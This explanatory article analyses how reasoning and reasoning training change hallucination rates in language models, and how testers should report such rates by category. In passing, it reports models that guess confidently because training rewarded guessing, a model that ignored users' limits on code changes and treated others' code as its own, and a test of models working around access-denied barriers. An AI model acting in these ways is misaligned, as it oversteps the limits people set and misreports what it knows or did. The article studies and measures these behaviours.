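The percentages are shares of all questions. Reasoning corrected about a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers and made about one in seven of its right answers wrong. Wang and colleagues call these newly wrong answers "thinking-induced hallucination", and found that the reasoning behind them often contained remarks such as "Hmm, not sure". Some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Running the model twice without reasoning would show how much its answers vary anyway.

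Reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of those they had not stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can train them to reason better.

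### Deciding whether to answer

Reasoning training can also make a model less likely to say that it has no answer. In the clearest experiment on this, Song, Shi and Zhao (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested each model before and after training.

During this training, a correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned nothing, so guessing could only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in most tests of language models. All four models became much less likely to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. On one set of unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said it 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

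In one math problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers, starting at 1, on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. Song and colleagues removed the condition that the numbers start at 1, which made many answers possible. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. This error is closer to inventing an input than to misremembering a fact.

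Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. On the same test as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined to answer 85% of the time, far more often than before any reinforcement learning. Two of the other models improved about as much. The fourth, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points, although it fell by ten on one small test.

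A modest change in the training problems reversed the loss of caution while the models still learned to reason, so the loss came from what the training rewarded. The improvement carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined these 99% of the time. But all the answerable questions in the experiment were about mathematics, so the results don't show whether the model also began to decline ordinary factual questions it could have answered.

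*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss across more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the question gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less, even on mathematics and science questions.

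Both reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models, and Yao and colleagues found that models trained only in this way tended to lose accuracy too. The 24% may therefore overstate the effect on models trained more fully. But Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developer published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages, then fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. This agrees with Song and colleagues' experiment.

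Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models instructions describing the situations in which they should not answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more.

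### More reasoning from the same model

Many reasoning models have a setting that controls how much they write before answering. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions, varying how much the models wrote either with such settings or by forcing a model to continue when it tried to stop. None of the models could search the web, and most were instructed to answer only when sure.

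More reasoning rarely made the models more accurate, and it often increased the share of questions they answered wrongly. On SimpleQA, this share rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting.

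Grok-3 mini, however, gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, and its error rate on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points. Here too, the change was mostly in how often the model answered. Of the SimpleQA questions where longer reasoning removed an error, it abstained on 93.1% and answered 6.9% correctly.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher had received an honor. At low reasoning effort, it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to fairly confident wording about 2005, which was wrong, and made up supporting details. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe.

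Zhao and colleagues' measurements of where wrong answers appear are weaker evidence for this explanation. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, which they describe as appearing earlier. But the reasoning at high effort was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as much text.

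Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that more reasoning has limited value for arbitrary facts. A model's written steps depend only on the question, the model's fixed parameters and chance. The steps can't add information about someone's birthday that is missing from both the question and the parameters. More text therefore can't raise accuracy above a ceiling set by what the model has stored. This is compatible with the gains that Gekhman and colleagues found, because a model that answers immediately may be well below its ceiling. Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can be better than none, even if further reasoning adds little.

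Jung and Gonen (2026) found the opposite effect in *PhantomBench*, where gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort when asked about things that do not exist. They made up terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" by combining parts of real ones, and counted any response that did not abstain as a hallucination. At low effort, the model answered 73% of questions asking where such a term came from and 55% of those asking when. At medium effort, these rates fell to 44% and 31%.

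Jung and Gonen used different prompts from Zhao and colleagues, which may explain part of the contrast. They also counted only runs that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space first. If it would have made something up in those unfinished runs, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Jung and Gonen conclude that longer reasoning alone can't explain why the reasoning models they tested hallucinated more than most of the others.

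### Keeping to supplied information

Liu and colleagues tested models with and without reasoning on HalluWorld, their benchmark of simulated worlds, which mostly gives models the information they need to answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Questions and model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Directly visible facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Directly visible facts, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
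| Causes and effects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Causes and effects, Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% | 25.2% |
| Chess positions, GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning made both Claude models better at reading what was there and worse at predicting what would happen next, such as where a fire would spread. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps when it predicts future events.

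The chess result is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but it probably overstates how much reasoning reduces hallucination. Models without reasoning generally had only 256 tokens for their answer, while reasoning models had about 16,000 tokens to work through the problem. Many of the questions also require calculation, such as working out whether a move would put a king in check. A person who had to answer instantly would also get many wrong, and few people would call those mistakes hallucinations.

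Reasoning was less reliable at helping models recognize that information was missing. In one part of HalluWorld, a model answers questions about a long record of computer commands and their results. Any amount of reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy. But on questions that could not be answered from the record, the model did best at its high reasoning setting, and did worse at low, medium and extra-high than with no reasoning. There were only about 100 of these questions, so a few answers could change how the settings rank.

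The results for images and video are also mixed. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that eight reasoning models hallucinated more about images than the ordinary models they were made from. It attributes the difference to reasoning itself, but the additional training also changed the models in other ways. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on unanswerable questions about videos, reasoning improved abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points in one pair of models and worsened it in another. *TRAPSBench* concludes that the benefit depends on how the developer trained the model to reason.

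None of these tests measures whether a model adds true details to a summary. A model can become better at finding information in a text without becoming less likely to add information from elsewhere. Following instructions is a separate skill, and the MathIF results suggest that longer reasoning often makes models worse at it.

### OpenAI's reply and later models

When the Times reported the rise in 2025, OpenAI replied that hallucination is not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models. The word "inherently" makes this claim fairly easy to defend, because it is true as long as some reasoning models hallucinate no more than ordinary ones.

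In ChatGPT conversations, claims from OpenAI's next-generation reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, were less than half as likely to be false as those from the faster gpt-5-main. But these are two released models that may differ in other ways, so we can't assume that reasoning caused the improvement. The same caution applies to blaming reasoning for o3's hallucinations.

By autumn 2026, reasoning models also had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis ran the two with the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at their "high" reasoning settings, and both usually abstained when they did not know the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 also reasons before answering, but it guessed far more often. This wide range suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their reasoning models guess.

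The reply is therefore correct, but it doesn't rule out reasoning as a factor in the 2025 results. Song and colleagues found that a common form of reasoning training can make a model guess more, and Zhao and colleagues found that some finished models guess more when they reason for longer. Either effect could have contributed to o3's score on PersonQA. OpenAI has not published o3's results on the same questions before and after its reasoning training, which would test this.

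## Combined rates and reporting by category

Reasoning training can make a model better at recalling facts but less likely to admit that it doesn't know one. To say whether such a model hallucinates more overall, a tester has to merge the rates for several categories of error into one combined rate. Because those rates have moved in different directions, the choice of weights can determine whether the combined rate rises or falls.

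### How the weights decide the direction

A combined rate is a weighted average. If category *k* has an error rate *h*ₖ and a weight *w*ₖ, and the weights add up to 1, the combined rate is

*H* = Σ *w*ₖ*h*ₖ,

where Σ stands for adding up the products for all the categories. The table applies the formula to two invented models.

| Invented example | Older model | Newer model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
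| Factual fabrication | 10% | 6% | −4 |
| Unfaithfulness | 4% | 8% | +4 |
| Off-task answers | 6% | 3% | −3 |
| Combined, equal weights | 6.7% | 5.7% | −1.0 |
| Combined, weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 | 5.4% | 7.1% | +1.7 |

A law firm that mostly wants contracts summarized has good reason to give unfaithfulness a weight of 0.7, and given these numbers it should keep the older model, while someone who mostly asks factual questions should switch to the newer one. In this example, the combined rate rises if unfaithfulness has more than half of the total weight and falls if it has less than three sevenths. Between those values, the direction depends on how the tester divides the remaining weight.

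If the hallucination rate falls in every category and the weights stay the same, the combined rate also falls, whatever the weights are. If the rate falls in one category and rises in another, the combined rate can rise or fall depending on the weights. A combined rate therefore adds little when the categories move in the same direction, and depends on someone's judgment about the weights when they don't.

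### When the mix of tasks changes

Many testers never choose weights. They pool all their test items and divide the number of errors by the number of items, so each category's weight is its share of the items. The combined rate can therefore rise or fall because the mix of categories in the test has changed.

Suppose a tester runs the older model on 20% factual questions, 70% summaries and 10% formatting tasks, which gives the 5.4% combined rate in the table. If the tester then swaps the shares of factual questions and summaries, the combined rate rises to 8.4%, even though the model and its error rate in each category haven't changed.

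When the model and the mix both change, the tester can split the change in *H* into two parts:

change in *H* = Σ (average weight × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in weight).

Each average is halfway between the old and new values. Say the tester runs the newer model on 60% factual questions, 30% summaries and 10% formatting tasks. Its combined rate is 6.3%, 0.9 points above the older model's 5.4%. By this formula, the changed error rates account for 0.1 points of the increase and the changed mix for 0.8.

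The averages are a compromise, and other choices are equally legitimate. A tester could calculate the effect of the changed rates with the old weights and the effect of the changed mix with the new rates, or use the new weights and the old rates instead.

| Weights applied to the changed rates | Part from changed rates | Part from changed mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | +1.7 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
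| New weights | −1.5 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Average weights | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The parts of the split can even change sign depending on which model's rates are used. The older model hallucinates least on summaries, so replacing them with factual questions raises its combined rate, but the newer model hallucinates most on summaries, so the same replacement lowers its combined rate. Publishing only the split hides this choice of rates, while publishing the category rates and weights lets readers calculate any version.

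The mix of tests behind a combined score changes routinely. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests in its Intelligence Index, removed one and changed the weights. The index measures general ability, and hallucination is only a small part of it, but it gives an idea of how much the mix can affect a combined score. On version 4.1.1, which OpenAI quoted when it launched GPT-6 Astra, Astra scored 61.2, just 0.3 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which draws on newer tests, Astra scored 53, six points more than Sol.

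### Why category rates can't be added

Adding the category rates counts an answer twice if it has two kinds of error, so the sum can be far higher than the share of answers with any error.

Suppose the older model's invented rates of 10%, 4% and 6% all come from the same set of answers. If no answer has more than one kind of error, 20% of the answers are flawed. If every unfaithful or off-task answer also contains a fabrication, only 10% are. The newer model's share is between 8% and 17%, depending on the same kind of overlap. The share of flawed answers could therefore have fallen from 20% to 8% or risen from 10% to 17% with the same category rates.

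The auditors in the European Broadcasting Union's audit of news answers recorded every fault in each answer, so they could count the flawed answers directly. Most published rates can't be combined this way because they come from tests with no answers in common. For example, a fabrication rate may come from trivia questions and an unfaithfulness rate from summaries, so no single answer could have had both faults.

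### Four pairs of OpenAI models

The next table compares four successive pairs of OpenAI models under eight definitions. The short-answer results come from PersonQA for the first pair, SimpleQA for the second and AA-Omniscience for the other two. A blank cell means there is no measurement.

| What counts as an error | o1 to o3 | o3 to GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
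| Wrong short answers, share of all questions | Up (16% to 33%) | Down (46% to 40%) | Down (about 44% to 37%) | Down (about 37% to 19%) |
| Wrong short answers, share of attempts | Up (25% to 36%) | | Down (about 47% to 39%) | Down (about 38% to 23%) |
| Wrong short answers, share of non-correct responses | Up (30% to 80%) | | Down (about 89% to 86%) | Down (92% to 51%) |
| False claims in long answers | | Down (12.7% to 4.5%) | Down | |
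| Long answers with an error | | Down (22.0% to 4.8%) | Down (by 3%) | Down |
| Unfaithful summaries | Up (2.4% to 6.8%) | Down (6.8% to 1.4%) | | |
| Ignored instructions or limits | | | Up | Down (64% to 19%) |
| Invented actions or inputs | | Down (87% to 9%) | Unclear | Down |

The definitions mostly agree on whether a model does better or worse than the one it is compared with. Under every definition measured, o3 does worse than o1, GPT-5 does better than o3, and Astra does better than Sol. The definitions disagree only on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 made false statements less often but ignored users' limits on code changes more often.

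Error rates in different categories can move in the same direction by very different amounts. From o3 to GPT-5, wrong short answers fell by about 13% and descriptions of missing images fell by about 90%. A rate combining the two could show almost any improvement between those figures, depending on the weights.

The four pairs all come from one company, and other comparisons are less consistent. GPT-5 looked more faithful than GPT-4.1 on Vectara's old articles and less faithful on the new ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5 but made fewer false statements about its inputs.

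Ten of the 32 cells are blank. Neither of the 2026 pairs has a measurement of unfaithful summaries, so this table can't be used to claim that every kind of hallucination has declined. PersonQA results started the argument in 2025 and include the most quoted rise. According to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, OpenAI had not published PersonQA results for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 reversed that rise.

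Sol's 64% figure comes from a test that OpenAI built after training Astra. During office work, the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied message, and it fails if it looks for another way to get the task done. Both models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and the situations were mostly low-stakes. Many people would not call this kind of persistence a hallucination.

The entry for GPT-5.5's invented actions is "unclear" because there is little evidence. OpenAI found that in coding sessions, the model more often acted as though existing work was its own. It may have made false statements about who wrote the code, or only been willing to change it.

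### One model, two verdicts

Coverage of GPT-5.5 depends heavily on which denominator is used and which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 89%, according to AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Shows 50% Knowledge Accuracy but 89% Hallucination Rate*. That rate is the share of non-correct responses that were wrong answers. These figures are consistent with Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.5 is 14 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on the net score.

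Artificial Analysis attributed the 14-point gain largely to knowledge, with a modest improvement in hallucination. Out of every 100 questions, however, GPT-5.5 answered about seven more correctly and about seven fewer incorrectly, so each change contributed about half of the gain. The number left without a full answer stayed about the same. The hallucination rate changed little because its denominator shrank along with the number of wrong answers.

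The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) also reported the modest improvement. It then compared GPT-5.5's 86% with Claude Opus 4.7's 36% and concluded that GPT-5.5 looked "more like a step backward than a step forward" in declining to answer when it should. The comparison with Claude is fair, but it doesn't show a step backward, because GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, had done slightly worse.

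The Decoder later added a result from BullshitBench, which asks 100 plausible-sounding questions that make no sense, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them, roughly as often as GPT-5.4, so the hallucination rate by that definition was about the same.

The effect of the denominator is clearer over a longer series. Wrong answers made up 81% of non-correct responses for GPT-5, about 89% for GPT-5.4, 86% for GPT-5.5, 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra, alternately rising and falling with each release. As a share of all questions, wrong answers were about 49%, 44%, 37%, 37% and 19%, in the same order. The last two figures are estimates based on Artificial Analysis (2026), which found Sol slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5, and on Astra being four points more accurate than Sol. The models ran at different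 reasoning settings and the grader changed during the series, but neither is likely to explain a 30-point fall.

### A minimum report

Readers could answer most of these questions themselves if testers published a few more details with each rate. The table lists nine such details and fills them in for the comparison that Artificial Analysis summarized as Astra hallucinating half as much as Sol.

| Item | What to state | Sol and Astra on AA-Omniscience |
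|---|---|---|
| Category | The kind of error | Factual fabrication in short answers from memory |
| Counting rule | What makes an output an error, and how borderline cases count | A grading model marks the answer incorrect; partially correct answers don't count |
| Denominator | Numbers of correct answers, errors and abstentions | 92% and 51% of non-correct responses; accuracy up 4 points; abstentions not stated |
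| Unit | Claim, answer or whole task, with the average length | One short answer |
| Tools and reasoning setting | Search, files and other tools; reasoning effort | No search; "max" effort for both |
| Severity | How many of the errors are serious | Not stated |
| Version | Edition of the questions and the grader | Not stated; judging by the date, the original questions and the grader adopted in August |
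| Uncertainty | Margin of error | Not stated; about 2 points from sampling |
| Rerun | The older model's result on the same version | Given, but without saying whether Sol's earlier answers were graded again |

The claim about Astra holds up well. Its wrong answers roughly halved as a share of all questions too, so the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of denominator. The sampling error is small because even a model that answers 65% of 6,000 questions correctly leaves about 2,100 from which to calculate the rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores after its August update, which included the grader for this test, but a shift that small can't explain a drop of 41 points. Most headline readers won't read the several pages or do the arithmetic needed to check all this.

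#### Counts and absolute rates

When a tester doesn't report how many answers fall into each category, people guess at the counts. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* gives GPT-5.5 "1.51 false-confident answers for every correct one". That number is 86 divided by 57, but the 86% is a share of the non-correct responses, while the 57% is a share of all questions. The model gave about 37 wrong answers for every 57 right ones, or 0.65 per correct answer.

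Relative changes are even harder to use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that, on conversations in which users had flagged errors, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that claims were 23% more likely to be correct. A one-third fall in false claims could be a drop from 30% to 20% or from 3% to 2%, and the relative change in correct claims would be quite different in the two cases. Without at least one absolute rate, the results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can't be joined into a series. It is also unclear whether the two comparisons used the same conversations.

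#### Length and severity

Average length belongs in the report because a longer answer has more room for errors. OpenAI already adjusts for length in HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against doctors' criteria and tends to give longer answers higher scores. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the unadjusted score rose from 63.1 to 64.2 while the average answer grew from 2,904 to 4,222 characters, but the length-adjusted score fell from 57.7 to 50.9. OpenAI reports all three numbers for each model. It could do much the same for factual errors by giving the number of claims per answer, as it did for GPT-5 in August 2025.

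Of all the items, severity has the least agreement on how to report it. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI has a separate figure for high-stakes prompts. That figure sorts questions by how much is at stake rather than errors by how serious they are, so it still counts a trivial slip in a legal answer.

A legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, is stricter. Graders check each document the model produces against the source files. A document that contains a "material hallucination" gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This rule suits legal work, where one invented clause can make a contract useless, but it would suit brainstorming poorly. Someone still has to decide which hallucinations are material.

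#### Versions and reruns

OpenAI's results for o3 are the clearest example of why older models should be rerun when new ones are tested. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 answered 51% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, and in August it reported 46%. GPT-5 answered 40% wrongly, an improvement of eleven points on the April figure or six on the August one. Six is the better estimate because OpenAI published the August results for both models together, and the other five points reflect some change in the model version or the test.

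OpenAI now warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and data change. In September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests for the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it also published Astra's results on the updated tests, so Astra has scores in both the old series and the new one.

### What testers already publish

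Most items on the list have a precedent somewhere, though no tester publishes them all.

Anthropic comes closest to reporting by category, since it tests factual and situational hallucinations separately. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it reported factual results for Claude Mythos Preview on four question sets. One, ECLeKTic, covers 12 languages and uses facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. On another, 100Q-Hard, the model was right on 60.1% of questions and unsure on 12.9%. Because Anthropic gives both numbers, readers can infer that about 27% of the answers were wrong. However, not all of the tests continue from model to model, and the missing-context tests ended after Mythos 5.

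Google's FACTS Leaderboard has four parts, which cover questions about images, factual questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, and answers based on a supplied document. The overall score is a combined rate, the plain average of the four parts. Google also publishes the score for each part, so anyone who never uses images can drop that part and average the rest. But a single part can still combine categories, as the document test does with unfaithful and off-task answers.

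Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for AA-Omniscience: accuracy, the hallucination rate and the net score. Any two of them determine the third, but readers cannot work out from them how the responses that are neither correct nor incorrect divide into partial answers and abstentions. Replacing one of the three figures with the abstention rate would give readers that breakdown.

Vectara lists an answer rate and an average summary length beside each model's hallucination rate, so readers can spot a model that scores well by refusing or by writing very little. OpenAI replaced single scores with curves in its preview system card for GPT-5.6 to show how results change as the model reasons for longer. Its card for Astra gives 95% confidence intervals for the attempts to get around the model's safety training.

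Other testers measure the categories separately and then announce an overall ranking. The University of Hong Kong assessed how well 37 models avoid factual errors and stay consistent with the context. GPT-5 came first in its thinking mode and second in its automatic mode. The ranking alone doesn't show whether GPT-5 led on both abilities or did well enough on one to make up for a weaker result on the other.

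Several researchers have asked for finer reporting. Liu, Gangal and colleagues want every tester to state the reference world, the view and the conflict policy. Those three statements would specify the category and most of the counting rule. Reuel and Hardy made a more basic complaint, about the number of test items in OpenAI's hallucination benchmark.

Their proposals mostly describe a test at one point in time. To show a trend, a tester also needs to report the version and the rerun, because even two perfectly documented tests may not be comparable.

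### Objections

#### Cost

Most of the list costs nothing extra to publish, because the tester has to know the category, setting, version and counts to run the test. Rerunning an older model costs money, but not much by a developer's standards. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis spent about $1,200 to run its entire Intelligence Index on GPT-5.5 at medium effort and about $4,800 to run it on Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. A hallucination test is only one part of that index.

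Human judgments are expensive, and a small academic group may not be able to afford separate labels for severity. Testers can no longer rerun some older models. If they saved those models' answers, they can have a new grader mark them, but they can't get answers to new questions.

#### Small samples

Dividing a test into categories makes each rate less certain. With 2,000 answers and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about one percentage point. With eight categories of 250 answers each, the margin is about 2.7 points per category, enough to hide most changes from one release to the next.

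Giving both models the same questions makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose an older model gets 100 of 2,000 questions wrong and its successor gets 80 wrong. If the tester treats the results as unrelated samples, the one-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.3 points and could easily be chance. But if the tester compares the answers question by question and finds that both models failed on 60 questions, only the older one on another 40, and only the newer one on another 20, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points and the improvement is probably real.

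If even this isn't enough, the tester can report that a category shows no detectable change. Pooling the categories would narrow the margin of error, but whether the combined rate rises or falls may depend on the mix of categories.

#### Disputed borders

Readers of the same summary often disagree about whether an addition is benign, as the FaithBench annotators did. Publishing separate rates for categories that experts can't reliably tell apart may seem pointless.

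A combined rate doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody still has to decide whether a borderline case counts. Bao and colleagues handled this well by publishing the rate under three definitions, from strict to broad. If a newer model does better on all three, the dispute doesn't affect the trend. If the direction changes from one definition to another, as it did between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, readers know that the result depends on a contested judgment. If an answer has errors in two categories, the tester can count it in both and report how many answers overlap.

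#### More figures to choose from

Reporting more figures also lets a company's marketing department choose the most flattering ones, and this objection is harder to answer. If a tester compares two equally good models on eight independent measures, and each measure has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. A developer could announce that result and ignore the rest.

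The remedy for selective reporting is to choose the list of measures before testing and publish every result for every release. Without a fixed list, readers can't see how a developer chose which figures to report. OpenAI has reported the rates of false claims and faulty responses for some releases but left out the claim-level rate for others. There may be good technical reasons for that, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed its method or chose the better number.

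#### The need for one number

Most people will never read nine items about a test, and someone choosing between two chatbots may reasonably want a single score. Artificial Analysis accepts in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that its own single-score index has limits, but considers it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric".

A single score can be reported alongside the rates for each category. Governments publish one inflation rate along with the price changes and spending weights behind it, so a pensioner who spends heavily on heating can see why their own bills rose faster or slower than the official rate. A hallucination index could work the same way if its publisher gave the category rates and weights, and recalculated past results whenever the weights changed.

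In a news story, a sentence often works better than a number. A journalist could write that Astra made fewer errors than Sol in every category measured, but that nobody had compared their summaries. Similarly, a journalist could write that GPT-5.5 made fewer false statements than GPT-5.4 but more often went beyond the limits users set on its work.
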